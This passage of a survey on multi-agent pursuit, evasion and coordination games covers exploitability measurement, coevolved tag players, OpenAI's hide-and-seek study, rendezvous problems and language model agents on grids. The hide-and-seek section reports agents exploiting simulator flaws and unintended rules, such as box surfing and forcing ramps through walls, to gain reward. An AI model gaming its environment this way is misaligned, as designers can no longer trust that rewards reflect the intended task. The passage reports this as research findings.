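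The attacker found between 86% and 99.6% of the exact NashConv in two games small enough to solve exactly, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice. In a much larger simplified poker game, it found 99% of the exact figure for a player that moved at random, but only 69% for one that always called. An older method with hand-written poker rules found 65% for the random player and 99% for the one that always called. Since each result is a lower bound, it is best to use several different attackers and report the largest figure.

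The study also shows that a direct match can understate how exploitable a player is. The researchers trained an ordinary learner on 100,000 games of Leduc poker. A player close to equilibrium won 0.72 points per game against it, but best responses would have won 2.39 on average, half of the learner's NashConv of 4.78. The learner was slightly easier to exploit than random play, whose NashConv was 4.74. In Liar's Dice the difference was much smaller, with a match result of 0.66 and an average of 0.79 for best responses. The paper compares the match results with the whole NashConv instead of half of it, which makes both differences look larger than they are.

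Exploitability cannot separate strong players from weak ones in games where one mistake is enough to lose. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. In the turn-based 5 by 5 chase, an evader that the pursuer can force into a single losing mistake has an exploitability of 2, the same as an evader that never leaves its corner. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it can beat the player. On a small board, a researcher can instead count the starting positions from which the player gets the result that perfect play would achieve.

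### A guard that seemed to have nothing to gain

Adalat and colleagues give a clear example of a failed search, although they do not present it as one. Their guard and intruder move for up to 100 steps on a slippery grid, where moves sometimes go wrong. In the capture version, the guard has to touch the intruder, while the intruder has to avoid the guard and all other collisions. The players trained together for about a million steps in each of five runs, and the researchers tested each run on 1,000 new games. The guard's success rate was 0.000 and the intruder's was 1.000.

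To look for weaknesses, the researchers froze one player at a time, trained the other for six more rounds, and compared the results over 64 games. Neither player improved against its frozen opponent, so the estimated NashConv was 0.000, as it would be at an equilibrium.

However, the paper also gives the guard's game value, about 0.130, which means that the best possible guard touches the intruder in about 13% of games, whatever the intruder does. The trained guard could have gained at least that much by changing its strategy while the intruder kept its own. This is well over the study's tolerance of 0.05, but the search found no improvement. The intruder's perfect record was also partly due to the weak guard it faced, because no intruder can succeed more than about 87% of the time against the best guard. Adalat and colleagues use the 0.130 only to explain why more training could not raise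 the guard to its 30% target.

The search probably failed because the guard is rewarded only if it touches the intruder. A guard that never does so gets no signal about what to change, so a little more training doesn't improve it. The way results were selected may also have contributed. For each game, the researchers reported the learning method that gave any one player the highest success rate, which favours runs where the other player did badly.

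The paper itself warns that low scores do not prove stability. With *N* test games, *m* players and 95% confidence, the margin of error on each measured gain is

√(2 ln(2*m*/0.05)/*N*)

With two players and 32 games, the margin is 0.52. With the 64 games of the guard test it is 0.37, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 3,500 games. Small samples can also inflate the score, because apparent gains count toward it and apparent losses do not. A trained opponent therefore gives a reliable lower bound only if the researchers measure its advantage over enough new games.

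### Cross-play, fixed opponents and new maps

Other tests take less compute because they need no new training. Cross-play matches players from separate training runs to test whether they depend on the partners they trained with, as they did in the laser tag experiments of Lanctot and colleagues. It can miss weaknesses that all the runs share, which are common when the runs use the same algorithm.

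Results are comparable between studies that use the same fixed pool of opponents. The pool can include random players, hand-written rules, exact policies and older learned players. The most useful figure is the player's worst result against the pool, because the game value minus that result is a lower bound on exploitability. A player can have a good average and still do badly against one opponent. Results also depend on what the opponents know. On some maps, the pursuers in *R2PS* did much worse against an evader that knew their next move.

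Testing a player on maps it has never seen shows whether its skill carries over, which its exploitability on a single map cannot show. The learned pursuers in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* did far better on an open grid than on some street maps, so an average over maps depends heavily on which maps the researchers choose. Running a simple baseline on each map, such as pursuers that only follow shortest paths, helps show which maps are hard.

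### Why one rating can mislead

An Elo rating, the system used in chess, summarizes many results in one number per player. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal ratings predict an even match, and a lead of 400 points predicts a score of about 0.91.

Ratings work badly when results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an evader runs into one of three dead-end corridors, and a pursuer that cannot see it picks one to search. In each match, each player takes each role once, scoring one point for each capture and losing one each time it is caught. Ann, Ben and Cat play fixed policies, and Dan picks corridors at random.

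| Player | Runs to | Searches | Against Ann | Against Ben | Against Cat | Against Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | left | middle | – | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben | middle | right | −1 | – | +1 | 0 |
| Cat | right | left | +1 | −1 | – | 0 |
| Dan | random | random | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Dan's scores are averages over many matches. Although Ann always beats Ben, Ben always beats Cat, and Cat always beats Ann, all four players average 0, so they get the same rating and the formula predicts an even match for every pair. The rating also doesn't distinguish Dan, whose random choices are an equilibrium, from the other three, who lose every match to a prepared opponent.

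A player's rating can also change just because the pool of players changes. If two more copies of Ben join, Ann wins three matches, loses one and draws on average with Dan, for an average of +0.4. Dan still averages 0, so Ann now has the highest rating even though she is as easy to beat as before. Timbers and colleagues caution that ratings depend on the pool and become unreliable when A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. In a chase, a single rating for both roles can also mix skill with the advantage the rules give one side, so pursuers and evaders need separate ratings.

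### What a study of such a game should report

- The rules, including the legal moves, whether players can stay put, the order of play, what each player sees, the definition of capture, the time limit and the starting positions.
- The game value for each type of start, or the best known bounds on it, and how well a simple hand-written player does.
- The opponents, what they know and how much training they received, with the player's worst result as well as its average.
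- Whether the exploitability figure is a sum, an average or a maximum, whether it is exact or comes from a trained opponent, and the discount factor.
- The number of separate training runs with different random seeds, the result of each, and the number of test games. A thousand games fix one run's success rate to within about four percentage points, but do not show how much the next run would differ.
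- The maps used for training and testing, how the researchers chose them, and the result on each one.

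## When do new tactics appear in training?

When two opponents learn together, each side's new tactic sets a harder task for the other. In 2019, Joel Leibo and colleagues called the resulting sequence of tactics an autocurriculum. On the 5 by 5 board with rests, suppose the evader starts training by sitting in its corner. The pursuer learns to walk there, so the evader now loses by sitting still and has a reason to learn the sidestep. The sequence ends early because the pursuer cannot counter a well-timed sidestep. An autocurriculum can also cycle through the same tactics, as it does for independent learners in the 2 by 2 chase.

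The idea comes from biology, where Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described arms races between species in 1979. Better predators put pressure on their prey to improve, and better prey put pressure on their predators. In *Co-Evolution of Pursuit and Evasion I*, Miller and Cliff (1994) argued that researchers should study these arms races by simulating evolution, and that chases were a good place to start because they are so common among animals.

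### Programs that evolved to play tag

In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, from the same year, Reynolds evolved programs that play tag on an open plane instead of a grid. Two players move at constant speed, and each program turns the opponent's relative position into a steering angle. When the pursuer gets within one vehicle length of the evader, they swap roles. A player's score is the share of the game's 25 steps it spends as the evader.

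Reynolds started with 1,000 to 5,000 random programs. The computer repeatedly combined parts of two good programs into a new one, scored the new program in four games against each of six random members of the population, and deleted another program to make room. A program only had to do better than its current rivals, because no expert player took part.

In the first run both players moved at the same speed, so a pursuer could never catch an evader heading straight away from it. Early on, evaders that never turned did fairly well because the pursuer often happened to start behind them. Pursuers that moved erratically survived by tagging aimless evaders. Then a short evasion rule spread through the population: go straight if the pursuer is behind, otherwise turn more or less at random. The pursuers got better at catching poor evaders, but this only removed those evaders from the population,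 and the rest escaped easily.

Reynolds then made the pursuer 25% faster, and play kept improving in both roles. He could measure this because his players turn instantly, so a perfect pursuer simply heads straight for the evader and a perfect evader heads straight away. A perfect player scored 93% against the first random programs. Its score was about 60% after 22,000 new programs, and later between 55% and 60%. After about 215,000 programs, one of the best scored 49.3% against the perfect player over 100 games, where 50% is an even match.

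That program was nearly perfect only in the situations it usually met. As pursuer it steered well when the evader was ahead, and as evader it steered well when the pursuer was behind. When the opponent was on the other side, it turned round. It was under little pressure to do better, because one turn brought it back to a familiar situation.

### Telling progress from cycling

Most chases have no known perfect player to use as a fixed benchmark. Scores within the population are a poor substitute because they can stay flat while both sides improve, which biologists call the Red Queen effect.

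Floreano and Nolfi encountered the problem in *Adaptive Behavior in Competing Co-Evolving Species* (1997), using two simulated robots in a walled arena 47 centimetres square. The predator could see the prey within a 36-degree angle, while the prey was twice as fast but could sense only things within 3 centimetres. They evolved the connection strengths of each robot's small neural network over 100 generations, with 100 predators and 100 prey. They scored each robot against the best opponents of the previous ten generations.

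The scores rose and fell in waves, and neither side came to dominate. By generation 20 the predator tracked the prey by sight while the prey followed the walls. By generation 70 the prey spun on the spot and backed away when attacked. Around generation 90 the predator used what the researchers called a spider strategy, backing slowly up against a wall and waiting for the fast prey to run into it.

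To find out whether the later robots were better, Floreano and Nolfi used Cliff and Miller's test, which matches the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of every earlier generation. The predators of about generation 90 did well against their contemporaries but could hardly catch the best prey of generations 0 to 10, 35 to 50 or 70 to 80. Floreano and Nolfi concluded that these predators had adapted to the ten most recent champions, the only opponents used in selection. The result is consistent with strategies cycling but does not prove it, because a "spider" predator, which waits for prey to come to it, will fail against any prey that stays away, whether or not earlier predators used the same strategy.

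Floreano and Mattiussi's *Coevolution* describes the Master Tournament, which summarizes this test by averaging each champion's results against all earlier champions. A rising average is a sign of progress. If the population is cycling, a new champion beats some of its ancestors and loses to others.

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano asked whether arms races arise in artificial evolution. According to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), they concluded that competition does not guarantee steady improvement, because populations can cycle. Keeping ancestors as opponents reduces the cycling, but selection increasingly rewards beating the ancestors instead of the current rivals.

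Later experiments ran for much longer. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) reports 150,000 generations of predator and prey robots, with tests every 10,000 generations against past and future opponents. Average scores stayed fairly level, but later robots generally did better than earlier ones against both groups. The results against future opponents are stronger evidence of progress, because the robots could not have adapted to those opponents.

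*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared four training methods on a predator-prey task. All four led to long-term improvement against opponents in general, but they differed in how fast they progressed and how often they slipped back. The best was a new method called Generalist. If the opponents in these tests all come from a single run, the tests can miss a weakness that the opponents share and none of them exploits.

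Floreano and Nolfi's experiment is also relevant to the mixed strategies in exact solutions. In one version, evolution could add random noise to each connection in a robot's network. In another, the connections could change during the chase in response to what the robot sensed and did. Prey used the noise to move unpredictably, while predators benefited more from the changing connections.

### OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

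The longest sequence of tactics in this line of work comes from a game with movable objects. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a physics simulation, not on a grid. The arena contained random walls and rooms, two ramps, and three to nine boxes, at least three of them long. Agents could move, grab an object, or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

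A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, so the hiders had time to run or rearrange the arena. After that, each hider received +1 on every step when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and each seeker received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square, but there was no explicit reward for using boxes or ramps.

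The agents trained by self-play with proximal policy optimization. Each agent acted on what it could see, but during training a second network estimated future rewards using information about the whole arena. The table lists the six stages and the feature of the game that made each one possible.

| Tactic | Side | Total games played | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | from the start | the reward depends on being seen |
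| Building a shelter from boxes and walls | hiders | about 25 million | boxes lock, and the hiders get 96 steps alone |
| Moving a ramp to the shelter and climbing in | seekers | about 100 million | ramps are movable and lead over walls |
| Dragging the ramps away and locking them | hiders | about 110 million | seekers cannot undo the hiders' locks |
| Riding a box to the shelter ("box surfing") | seekers | about 380 million | agents can push themselves along while off the ground |
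| Locking every box before building | hiders | later still | seekers cannot undo the hiders' locks |

The stages are easier to see in how the agents used objects than in their rewards. When hiders began to build shelters, they moved and locked many more boxes during the preparation phase. Their reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock all the boxes, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

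### What the sequence depended on

The tactics that appeared depended heavily on the amount of computation. The standard set-up trained a network of 1.6 million parameters on batches of 64,000 short sequences of ten steps each. In the experiments on scale, it needed 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach the fourth stage, locking the ramps. Halving the batch to 32,000 barely changed the number of games required, but training never converged with batches of 16,000 or 8,000. Without the network that saw the whole arena, the agents never got past using ramps on the same computing budget. If agents learn only a few tactics, the reason may be that training was too small, so the absence of a tactic is weak evidence that the game doesn't allow it.

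Random layouts also affected how many stages appeared. One hider against one seeker still went through all six stages if the walls and starting positions were random, even with a fixed set of seven boxes. The full sequence therefore does not require teams, so it is relevant to two-player games. Without walls, teams of one to three reached four stages, while one against one reached only two, with the hider running away and holding a box as a shield. Fixing the starting positions as well still left two stages. Baker and colleagues explain that few sequences of actions lead to a reward from a tool, and random layouts make the agents more likely to find one.

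Changing the minimum number of long boxes also made training take far longer, as did giving each agent its own locks instead of having teammates share them.

Baker and colleagues also tried a simpler arena with one fixed room in a corner and ramps that could not be locked. The hiders blocked the doors with boxes, and the seekers used a ramp to climb in. The hiders then learned to pull the ramp into the room before blocking the doors, which keeps it away from the seekers just as locking it at the edge of the arena does.

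### Tactics the designers did not want

The designers thought the ramp defence would be the last stage, but seekers then learned box surfing. They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed from the ramp onto the box, and rode it to the shelter. This worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it was off the ground, and a box it had grabbed moved with it.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects other examples from the project. In early versions the arena had no boundary, and hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, keeping the wall between themselves and the seekers. The designers added outer walls and the penalty for leaving the arena. Hiders later found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle forced it through the wall, permanently out of the seekers' reach.

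Whether such a tactic is an exploit depends on what the designers intended, because the agents learn under whatever rules the simulation applies, including its errors. A grid game leaves far less room for errors, since a short program can list every legal move, but it can still have them. For example, if both players move at once and the designer forgets to count swapping places as a capture, an evader can learn to escape by passing through its pursuer.

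Even in a game without errors, the designers could not always predict what the agents would learn. In one variant, seekers earned points for collecting food and hiders lost the same number. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the still-frozen seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes. In hindsight, the tactic follows from the rules, which let hiders touch frozen seekers.

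### What the agents could do afterwards

A tactic that works in the game may not be a general skill. To test this, Baker and colleagues gave agents trained in hide-and-seek five new tasks in the same simulation. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents trained to seek out rarely visited situations.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in an order they had to discover, and moving boxes onto marked spots. They were slightly worse than the exploring agents at counting boxes that had disappeared behind a wall. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they eventually did as well as agents trained from scratch but learned a little more slowly, even though they had already built shelters in millions of games.

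Comparing agents from different stages of training supports the same conclusion. On the task of locking a box and returning, agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first, so their memory or navigation had improved. On the tasks that involved moving objects, agents from the first stage, which had not yet used tools, did about as well as later ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network mixes its skills in a way that makes them hard to reuse.

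They also expect the sequence to end at six stages unless someone adds to the game, because it allows only a limited number of tactics. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) offers a faster simulator for up to 20 seekers, with hiders that can stand still, move at random or work against them, but it is a tool for training search teams and does not repeat the 2019 experiment. *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating it, using pretrained models as players that start with general knowledge of objects and tools.

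### Two pursuers on a bounded grid

Xu and Dang (2025), in *Emergent behaviors in multiagent pursuit evasion games*, looked for new tactics on a bounded grid with much simpler rules than the OpenAI simulation. They trained both sides with reinforcement learning. They defined six basic pursuit actions (flank, engage, ambush, drive, chase and intercept), which two pursuers can combine in 21 ways, including pairs in which both do the same thing. After training, the pursuers succeeded in 99.9% of 1,000 games from random starting positions.

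How impressive a high success rate is for the pursuers depends on what the rules guarantee. On an open board where players take turns, move in four directions and may stay put, two perfect pursuers always win. If diagonal moves are also legal, one is enough. In either game, a success rate near 100% means that training came close to the best result the rules allow. That is a real achievement for the learning method, but it is little evidence of how good the tactics are. If everyone moves at once and a pursuer must land on the evader's cell, the evader can sometimes survive by guessing well, so the same rate would be more impressive.

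A simple baseline would help separate these cases, since even pursuers that only followed shortest paths had a perfect record on an open grid in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*. The 1,000 games also do not show how well the trained pursuers would do against an evader trained to beat them.

Xu and Dang then grouped the players' paths with K-means. This method starts with a chosen number of group centres, assigns each path to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. Xu and Dang describe four cooperative strategies: serpentine corner encirclement, stepwise corner approach, same-side edge confinement and pincer flank attack.

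Three of the four names refer to a corner or an edge, the only places where two pursuers can surround an evader in the four-direction game. The learners found this out themselves, but a person could have predicted it from the rules.

K-means produces the requested number of groups from any data, even data with no natural groups. A group is more likely to be a distinct tactic if it appears again in separate training runs, or if the pursuers win less often when they are unable to use it.

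### What "emergent" can mean

Researchers usually call a tactic emergent if nobody programmed it or rewarded it directly, so the reward is the first thing to check. Li (2023) notes that most earlier studies of swarming with reinforcement learning used handcrafted rewards that encouraged swarming, openly or indirectly. In Li's predator-prey model, a predator received +1 for a capture and the prey received −1 for being caught, and a variety of group behaviours still appeared. Baker and colleagues used an almost equally simple reward, which depended only on who could see whom and on staying in the arena.

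The objects and legal moves can favour a tactic even when the reward doesn't. OpenAI's designers supplied lockable boxes, made some of them long, and gave the hiders a head start. These choices favoured building shelters, though the designers never told hiders to build them. The designers did not choose the order in which tactics appeared or how teammates divided the work, and they did not foresee box surfing.

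In a game small enough to solve exactly, a tactic may be new only to the learner. For example, on a board where players must move every turn, a pursuer might learn to reach a diagonal position and then mirror the evader's moves, but the exact solution already contains this tactic. The interesting findings are then how much training the learner needs and whether it settles on a tactic that works only against its current opponents.

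The name given to a tactic can imply more than the evidence supports. In Reynolds's first run, some evaders twitched about until the pursuer came close and then fled efficiently, as if "saving" their strength. Reynolds rejected this reading because his simulation did not model energy and the score did not reward conserving it. He guessed that the escape rule happened to work only at short range. He also said he had chosen his pictures of games for clarity and visual appeal, and that a random sample might have been more representative.

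The same caution applies to a behaviour that Xu and Dang call lazy pursuit, in which one pursuer does as little as possible while complementing the other. The pursuer saves effort only if the reward penalises moves. Otherwise it may be guarding an escape route, which the four-direction game would require, or it may be unnecessary, as it would be if diagonal moves were allowed. Replaying the same games without that pursuer would show which.

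## What changes when the players want to meet?

If both players earn a point for landing on the same cell and can see each other, they just walk towards each other. If they cannot see or talk to each other, the game is hard again, because each has to predict where the other will go, whereas a hider in hide-and-seek gains from being unpredictable.

The smallest example has two rooms. Each player starts round one in a random room and can stay or switch in each later round. If both choose at random every time, they have an even chance of being together in each round, so they take two rounds to meet on average. If one waits while the other searches, they always meet by round two, and take 1.5 rounds on average.

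The faster plan works only if the players know who waits. If both wait, or both switch every time, players who start apart never meet. Without agreed roles, the best they can do is choose at random. If each switches with probability *p*, a separated pair meets in the next round with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at ½ when *p* is ½. The lack of agreed roles therefore adds half a round on average.

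Both plans are equilibria, since a player whose partner chooses at random does equally well whatever it does. A test that changes one policy at a time and checks for gains would therefore not detect that the slower plan is worse. Unlike in a zero-sum game, the equilibria here have different values, and combining policies from different equilibria can fail completely. For example, if each player follows an equilibrium in which it is the one who waits, they may never meet.

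### Rendezvous without landmarks

Steve Alpern posed the general problem in 1976, according to *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2026). Two players are in separate rooms, each with *n* telephones, and every telephone in one room is wired to one in the other. In each round, each player picks up a telephone and says hello, hoping that the two telephones are connected. The players have no shared labels for the telephones, so they cannot agree to start with "number one".

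In the asymmetric version, the players can follow different strategies. The best plan is for one to stay put while the other tries every place in random order, which takes (*n* + 1)/2 rounds on average. In the symmetric version, both must follow the same strategy, which can involve chance. Anderson and Weber (1990), in *The rendezvous problem on discrete locations*, compare this to two friends who have lost each other in a shopping mall. In Anderson and Weber's strategy, each player treats the first place it visits as its home, then repeatedly chooses at random between staying at home for *n* − 1 rounds and visiting the other *n* − 1 places in random order.

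The table gives the average number of rounds until the players meet.

| Places | One waits, one searches | Best known shared strategy | Both choose at random every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.57 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.38 | 5 |

The shared strategies for two and three places are optimal, although the original proof for three was flawed and a correct one appeared only in 2012. Cembrano and colleagues proved that Anderson and Weber's strategy is not optimal for any larger number of places. Their improved strategy groups tours into blocks of three. If a player's first two tours in a block start at the same place, the third starts there too. Otherwise, it starts somewhere different from both. With four places, this saves about a thousandth of a round.

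Nobody knows the best strategy for four or more places, or has proved that adding places always makes the search longer. Even crude communication helps a lot. According to Weber's notes on the problem, if players can leave "I was here" messages, the average time to meet grows with the square root of the number of places instead of in proportion to it.

### Places that stand out

Real places are rarely identical. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described two parachutists who land in an area with several landmarks without having agreed where to meet. *Entangled Rendezvous* (Mironowicz, 2022) recounts Schelling's finding that people trying to meet without communicating tended to choose from a few obvious places, such as Grand Central Station in New York. These places, which he called focal points, stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs, so each player can expect the other to notice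 them too.

On the 5 by 5 board where players may rest, the centre is a natural focal point. Every cell is within four moves of it, so two players who know their own positions can walk there, wait, and meet within four turns without seeing each other. *Rendezvous Search on the Labeled Line* proves that going to the centre is the fastest plan on a line when the starting positions are distributed symmetrically around the centre and those farther out are no more likely than those nearer in. A 4 by 4 board has four central cells, so the players need another rule to choose one.

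If both players must move at the same time on every turn and they start on opposite chessboard colours, they never meet. This saves the evader in a chase, but when the players want to meet, both lose.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models find the same focal points as people. They gave more than 20 models sets of multiple-choice questions that about 50 people in Amsterdam and in Nottingham had answered, and measured how often two answers to the same question matched. When told only to pick an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did. When told to match a partner, they kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

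On the Nottingham questions, the models favoured options in the middle, whereas people also used cultural and other cues. Longer reasoning did not help. One model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the order. The models matched or outperformed people when asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans. The main comparison used open-weight models such as Llama 3 and GPT-oss, so newer models may behave differently.

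### Conventions and unfamiliar partners

When learners train together, they can create their own focal points. In the grid game Cooperative Reaching, two agents score by occupying the same corner. A pair that trains together can settle on any corner and then succeed every time. But if separate training runs settle on each of the four corners equally often, agents from different runs will meet only a quarter of the time. Laser tag players also did worse with partners from other runs, but the loss here is more extreme, and it can happen even if every agent plays perfectly with its own partner.

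Such a shared choice is a convention, which works because both players follow it, though another choice could have worked as well. To test whether agents can adapt to other conventions, *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) uses 15 kinds of scripted partner in Cooperative Reaching and a variant of it. Some always go to the same corner, some go to the nearest corner, and some choose one particular corner 55% of the time.

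A common training method is to create a varied population of partners and then train one agent to work with all of them. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, point out that this produces agents that always follow. If a partner heads for a poor meeting place but would have been willing to switch to a better one, the agent never finds out. Their method has three steps:

1. Train many agents in self-play and group them by which partners they work well with. Each group represents a convention.
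2. Train a second set of agents, each of which learns to adapt to some of the conventions but not all.
3. Train the final agent with partners from both sets.

The final agent has to find out what its partner can do, so it learns to try a better convention before adopting the one its partner chose.

In one test, two agents have to meet at one of six landmarks on an open plane rather than a grid. Each sees its own position and its distance to the landmarks, but only the other's velocity. The table gives the average reward as a percentage of the maximum possible with the same partner. It compares the best of seven rival agents in each case with the version of ConventionPlay that uses clustering to group conventions.

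| Partner | Equal landmarks: ConventionPlay | Equal landmarks: best rival | Unequal landmarks: ConventionPlay | Unequal landmarks: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to one landmark | 92% | 98% | 97% | 88% |
| Trained to adapt to some landmarks | 98% | 99% | 91% | 75% |
| Hand-written, can switch to one other landmark | 89% | 94% | 78% | 63% |

ConventionPlay's advantage appears only when some landmarks are worth more than others. If all are equal, following the partner is enough, and trying to change the partner's choice wastes time. Sriraman and colleagues measured this delay in a simpler game, in which two players try to choose the same option 20 times. When the partner never changed its choice, most rival agents adopted that choice within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay took three to six.

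An agent that plays well with strangers may not play well with a copy of itself. In an earlier version of the choosing game with unequal options, Sriraman and colleagues found that two copies of ConventionPlay earned only 60% of the possible reward, while two copies of a rival method earned 92%.

Another approach is to vary the task instead of the partner. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents with a single partner on a huge range of computer-generated tasks. These agents worked better with real people than agents trained by competing methods did. The researchers attribute this to general habits of cooperation. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined the two approaches by training a population of partners across many environments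 and then training an agent to work with them.

### When to rely on the other player

Players whose interests only partly overlap also have to decide whether to cooperate at all. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) changes Cooperative Reaching so that each corner is worth 1 point to some agents and nothing to others, and adds a centre cell that gives 0.2 points to an agent that reaches it alone. An agent that steps on any of these cells has to stay there, so it cannot correct a bad choice. An agent gets a noisy signal of which corners its partner values.

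Going to a corner is worth the risk only if there is more than a 20% chance that the partner will go there too. When the two agents had no corner in common, the right choice was therefore the centre, but every learning method sometimes sent agents to a corner to wait for a partner that had no reason to come. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization chose the right cell less than 30% of the time. The study's proposed method, which learns which goal to pursue separately from how to reach it, did best but still made this mistake.

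The stag hunt, a classic game theory model, has the same five-to-one payoff ratio. Two hunters earn 5 points each if they catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone for 1 point. If the partner goes for the stag with probability *q*, joining in earns 5*q* points on average, which beats the hare when *q* is above 0.2. The game has one equilibrium where both hunt the stag and another where both hunt hares, although both earn less from hares.

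Trust matters when the players want to meet. In a zero-sum chase, a player with an equilibrium policy does not need to rely on its opponent, but in a stag hunt, a player that goes after the stag gets nothing if its partner goes after a hare.

Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, used a stag hunt on a 5 by 5 grid, with one stag and two hares, to test whether language models could stand in for human players. They described 15 layouts to the models by giving each hunter's distance to the stag and to the nearest hare. They compared the models' choices with those of two expert judges and 30 people who knew little game theory.

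Cohen's kappa measured agreement with the experts, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, scored 0.60 and 0.58, while the 30 people scored 0.07. The models therefore agreed with the experts much more than ordinary players did, which is a drawback if they are meant to imitate ordinary players. Adding "You are risk averse" to the instructions moved the models' choices towards the hare, and adding "You are risk seeking" moved them towards the stag.

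The payoffs printed in the paper also wrongly give the 1 point to the player who hunts the stag alone and nothing to the one who hunts a hare, which would make the stag a safe choice. But the instructions to the models described the usual rules.

In a second test, the models moved one cell at a time alongside a scripted partner that chose between stag and hare at 70:30 odds. Their paths looked similar to those of human players, but this is weak evidence of human-like judgment. Even if the partner chose the stag only 30% of the time, going for it was worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points on average, compared with 1 for a hare, so any sensible player who knew the odds would have gone for the stag. The comparison also relied on a few example games instead of a measure of how similar the paths were.

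### Who gives way

Players can also share an interest in avoiding each other. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two agents to cross a 64 by 64 grid. In one layout the agents had to swap sides, and in the other their paths crossed at a right angle. Each agent was rewarded for reaching the far side, penalized slightly for every step, and penalized heavily for a collision. The agents learned with deep Q-networks, a neural-network version of Q-learning.

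Although the agents' positions were symmetric, one learned to go straight across while the other learned to step aside or wait. Which agent learned which behaviour was arbitrary and depended on which first found the reward. Reddi and Vinnicombe compare this to the game of hawks and doves, a model of animal conflict in which aggressive and peaceful strategies can coexist.

To see why the roles are stable, suppose an agent scores 10 points for going straight when the other gives way and 9 for giving way, and both lose 10 if they collide. These numbers are illustrative, but they follow the order of payoffs in the study. Each agent does best by giving way if the other goes straight and by going straight if the other gives way. The fixed roles are therefore an equilibrium, in which one agent scores 10 and the other 9.

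In a fairer equilibrium, each agent goes straight 5% of the time and gives way otherwise. They collide once in 400 crossings, and each earns 9 points on average. With the fixed roles, one agent earns more than this and the other earns no less. A zero-sum game has no such choice between equal and unequal equilibria.

The roles may not work with a new partner. Two agents from different training runs would collide if both had learned to go straight, and would waste time if both had learned to give way. Reddi and Vinnicombe did not test this or report how many training runs they did. People often avoid the problem with a rule that does not depend on whom they meet, such as always passing on the same side.

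## How well do language models play these games move by move?

A reinforcement learning agent usually practises a game many times before a test, but a language model can play from a written description of the rules without practice. Because the model only produces text, a program called a harness has to show it the board and carry out the moves it names. The model and harness together form a language model agent, and either can cause a poor result.

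### How a board becomes text and a reply becomes a move

The most direct way to show a model the board is to write one symbol for each cell. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses symbols that each take up exactly one token, the unit of text that a language model reads. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) puts a word such as "wall", "floor" or "key" in each cell. A harness can also list which cells connect, send a picture or give numbers. Justus and Baber considered pictures and coordinates for their stag hunt but used distances. Distances make the task easier, since a hunter that knows the stag is two steps away doesn't have to find it on the board.

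The harness then has to convert the reply into a move. The model in Arghal and colleagues' study names one of four directions at a time, while the models in Jiwatode and colleagues' study return one, five or ten numbers, each standing for a move. Some replies are unreadable, and others name a move that the rules forbid. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) asks the model again after an unreadable reply but discards an illegal action, which still counts toward the three actions a model can take per turn. In Arghal and colleagues' study, a model that tries to walk into a wall stays where it is.

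The rule for handling illegal moves can change who should win a chase. On a four-direction board where players must move every turn, the pursuer wins if the distance is odd at the start of its turn. If an illegal move counts as staying put, an evader at the edge of the board can walk into the wall once. The distance is then even on the pursuer's next turn, and the pursuer can never catch the evader unless one of them makes another illegal move.

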